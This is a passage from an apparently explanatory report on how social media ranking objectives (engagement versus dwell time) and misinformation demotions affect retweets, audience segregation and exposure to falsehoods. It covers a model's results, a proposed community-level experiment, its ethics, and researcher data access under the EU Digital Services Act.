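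$$\text{expected retweets}=\nu_u\times q_{ul}\times p_{ul}$$

Here $\nu_u$ is the number of posts user $u$ views in a month, $q_{ul}$ is the fraction of those views that go to leader $l$, and $p_{ul}$ is the chance that the user retweets a post from that leader after seeing it. A new ranking changes $q$, while a campaign that teaches people to spot manipulation changes $p$. The fraction of views is

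$$q_{ul}=\frac{A_l^{\gamma}\,\omega_{ul}}{\sum_j A_j^{\gamma}\,\omega_{uj}}$$

where $A_l$ is how much the leader posts, $\gamma$ sets how strongly posting more brings more views, and $\omega_{ul}$ is the recommender's preference for showing that leader to that user, which depends on what similar users retweeted.

Suppose a user views 100 posts from two leaders, with $\gamma=1$. Leader X posts 30 times and leader Y posts 10 times, but the recommender favours Y's posts by three to one, so each leader gets 50 views. If the user retweets 5% of X's posts and 20% of Y's, X gets 2.5 retweets and Y gets 10. In a chronological feed, X gets 75 views and Y gets 25, which leads to 3.75 retweets for X and 5 for Y. Total retweets fall from 12.5 to 8.75 and Y's share falls from 80% to 57%, even though the user's retweet rates are the same in both feeds.

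Simulating a chronological feed for everyone had a similar effect. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, and each user's attention spread over more leaders. Segregation, meaning the extent to which leaders' audiences split into groups with little overlap, decreased in every simulation. It still decreased in 86% of simulations when only a random tenth of users got the chronological feed. Teaching people to recognise manipulation cut retweets by about as much, but left segregation almost unchanged.

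Experiments on individuals have measured how people feel about the other party, and a chronological feed hardly changed those feelings. Segregation is a property of the whole network, so surveys of individuals can't measure it. The two results are compatible because audiences can overlap more without anyone feeling warmer towards the other party.

The fitted model predicted users' retweets better than repeating the previous month did in 54 of 55 months. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. The model tracked real changes in segregation less closely (a correlation of 0.61) than changes in retweeting (0.86).

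The model's weakest point is that its data do not show which posts people saw. Someone who retweets 5 of a leader's 100 posts may have seen all 100 and liked few of them, or seen 10 and liked half. Separating these cases requires assumptions about how views and retweets relate to past retweets. The model also assumes that people view as many posts in a chronological feed as in a ranked one, but people in the 2020 experiments spent less time on the chronological feed.

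The model represents a collective outcome, but it leaves out most of the reactions that make collective effects hard to study. In the model, leaders post the same things whatever the ranking, users can't start retweeting a leader they didn't retweet the month before, and effects don't pass from one user to another or from one month to the next. The model therefore can't test Clementson's argument.

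It doesn't estimate exposure to misinformation either, although it could probably be adapted to do so. The researchers had already marked 99 of the 583 leaders as untrustworthy, so adding up the predicted views for those accounts under each feed would give a first estimate. They would also need viewing times to compare engagement with dwell time, because retweet data doesn't include people who view a post without retweeting it.

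### An experiment that would answer the question

A decisive experiment would cross two objectives with two settings for demotions. Some communities would get a feed ranked by engagement and others a feed ranked by dwell time, and within each group the demotions would be on for half the communities and off for the rest. Continuing the invented example, the results might be:

| Share of untrustworthy posts | Demotions off | Demotions on |
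|---|---|---|
| Engagement weights | 5% | 2.5% |
| Dwell weights | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Engagement weights would then add 0.5 percentage points without demotions and 1 point with them. Researchers who studied only the deployed feeds would measure the 1-point difference but couldn't tell how much of it came from demotions working better on dwell scores.

All four groups should draw candidate posts from the same sources by the same rules, and each should have its own prediction models, so that behaviour in one group doesn't train the ranking in another. Fact-checkers who don't know which feed a post came from could judge a random sample of what people saw, including videos and plain text. The results should include the share of posts that were false and the number of false posts each person saw, because time spent would differ between the groups.

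Whole communities have to switch together, so that friends get the same kind of feed and creators get most of their audience from one group. Felton recommends this kind of trial for studying mass exposure to misinformation. It requires far more data, because people in one community see similar posts. If researchers sample $m$ posts from each community and $\rho$ measures how alike those posts are, they need

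$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times as many posts as they would if every post were independent. With 1,000 posts from each community and $\rho=0.01$, the earlier estimate of 59,000 posts per group becomes about 650,000 posts from 650 communities. Sampling ten times as many posts from each community would barely help, since the experiment would still need about 600 communities.

Larger communities leak less, because a smaller share of their members follow accounts outside them, but there are fewer of them to assign. Countries would leak least, but there are far too few of them, so Australia's new law can't substitute for an experiment, although Hutchinson suggests that other governments may treat it as a trial run. Australians will choose their own feeds, and the law also imposes other safety duties, so a change in misinformation there could have several causes.

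The experiment would probably have to run for a year or more. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos took months to show its eventual effect on watch time, and creators need time to notice a new reward and respond. The first few days would show the immediate effect of the objective, and later months would add the reactions of users and creators. At the end, researchers could rank the posts by each group's creators using both formulas. If the posts from engagement communities contained more misinformation under either formula, that would be good evidence for a change in supply.

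### Ethics

Researchers who turned demotions off would deliberately show some people more falsehoods, possibly about vaccines or in places where rumours have led to violence. Assigning whole communities to this treatment would be harder to justify, because the researchers couldn't get consent from every member, and someone who opted out would still see what friends passed on.

A safer version of the experiment would compare the usual demotions with stronger ones. It would still show whether demotions work differently under the two objectives, without reducing anyone's current protection. In the United States, where Meta has ended third-party fact-checking, the experiment could add demotions for some communities instead of removing them. Researchers could also avoid election periods, tell communities about the trial and decide in advance what level of harm would end it.

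Refusing to run such an experiment also raises ethical problems. Platforms test ranking changes on users all the time, and Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms typically don't disclose these tests. The public bears the risk of the changes without learning their effects.

### Who could run it

Only a platform could run the full design on a large commercial feed, because it controls the candidate posts, the models and the demotions. Academics have worked with Meta on experiments of this size, but the company decides whom to work with and what to allow.

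Researchers can use browser extensions to rerank feeds without a platform's permission, but *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, acknowledges that they can't use them to change the feeds of entire groups together. An extension also can't control which posts the platform supplies or how the platform retrains its models.

Researchers have more control on open platforms such as Bluesky. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that outsiders can build their own apps, recommendation systems and moderation services there, and test them on real users. Researchers could therefore vary the objective and the demotions separately, and record dwell time in their own app. But they would control only part of the platform, and would still have to persuade whole communities to join. Creators would have little reason to adapt unless the experimental feeds reached a large part of their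 audience. Results from Bluesky also might not apply to TikTok, where most posts are videos from strangers.

Outside researchers still need a platform's help even when its code is public. Before X released its weights in August 2026, researchers told Engadget that the code lacked the trained model and the training data, so they couldn't reproduce the ranking (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Weights alone don't solve this, because outsiders still need the predictions that the weights multiply.

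### Data access under European law

European law gives researchers a right to data, but not the power to run experiments. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes the article creates, one to public data and one that gives researchers vetted by a national regulator access to non-public data, such as exposure logs, moderation records and recommendation metrics. The non-public data would supply much of what outside studies of ranking lack, including how many people saw a post and whether the platform had demoted it.

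Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own randomised tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. These results could be the most valuable data for the question here. If a platform has already tried a higher dwell weight on a random 1% of users, outsiders could use the logs to check how much misinformation each group saw. Such tests would usually be too short to show how creators adapt, and they assign individuals rather than communities, but they would isolate the objective's immediate effect.

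A platform might argue that the law doesn't cover test results. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and that companies tend to interpret the word narrowly, as predefined and aggregated datasets. Such datasets wouldn't let researchers match individual posts to the people who saw them.

The route to non-public data has been slow. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026), and had not yet approved any, according to Bruns's notes from 16 September. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one application concerning TikTok, which a research team submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator replied the following February that the application had failed on five of seven counts, including insufficient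 proof that the team was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure.

Ireland's decisions matter most because most large platforms have their European base there. Its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, requires the data to be necessary and proportionate to the research (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). The research must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them. A study of ranking weights and misinformation should qualify because, under the Act, those risks include harm to elections, civic debate and public health.

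Requests made directly to the platforms have had mixed results. Bruns's research blog, Snurblog, reported in March 2026 that X rejected about three quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

Regulators may have more leverage over platforms than researchers do. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that very large platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators and reduce the risks they create, and that the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, which could in principle include a randomised trial of its ranking weights. Reddit, which the Commission designated a very large platform in August 2026, would suit such a trial because its users already sort themselves into thousands of communities.
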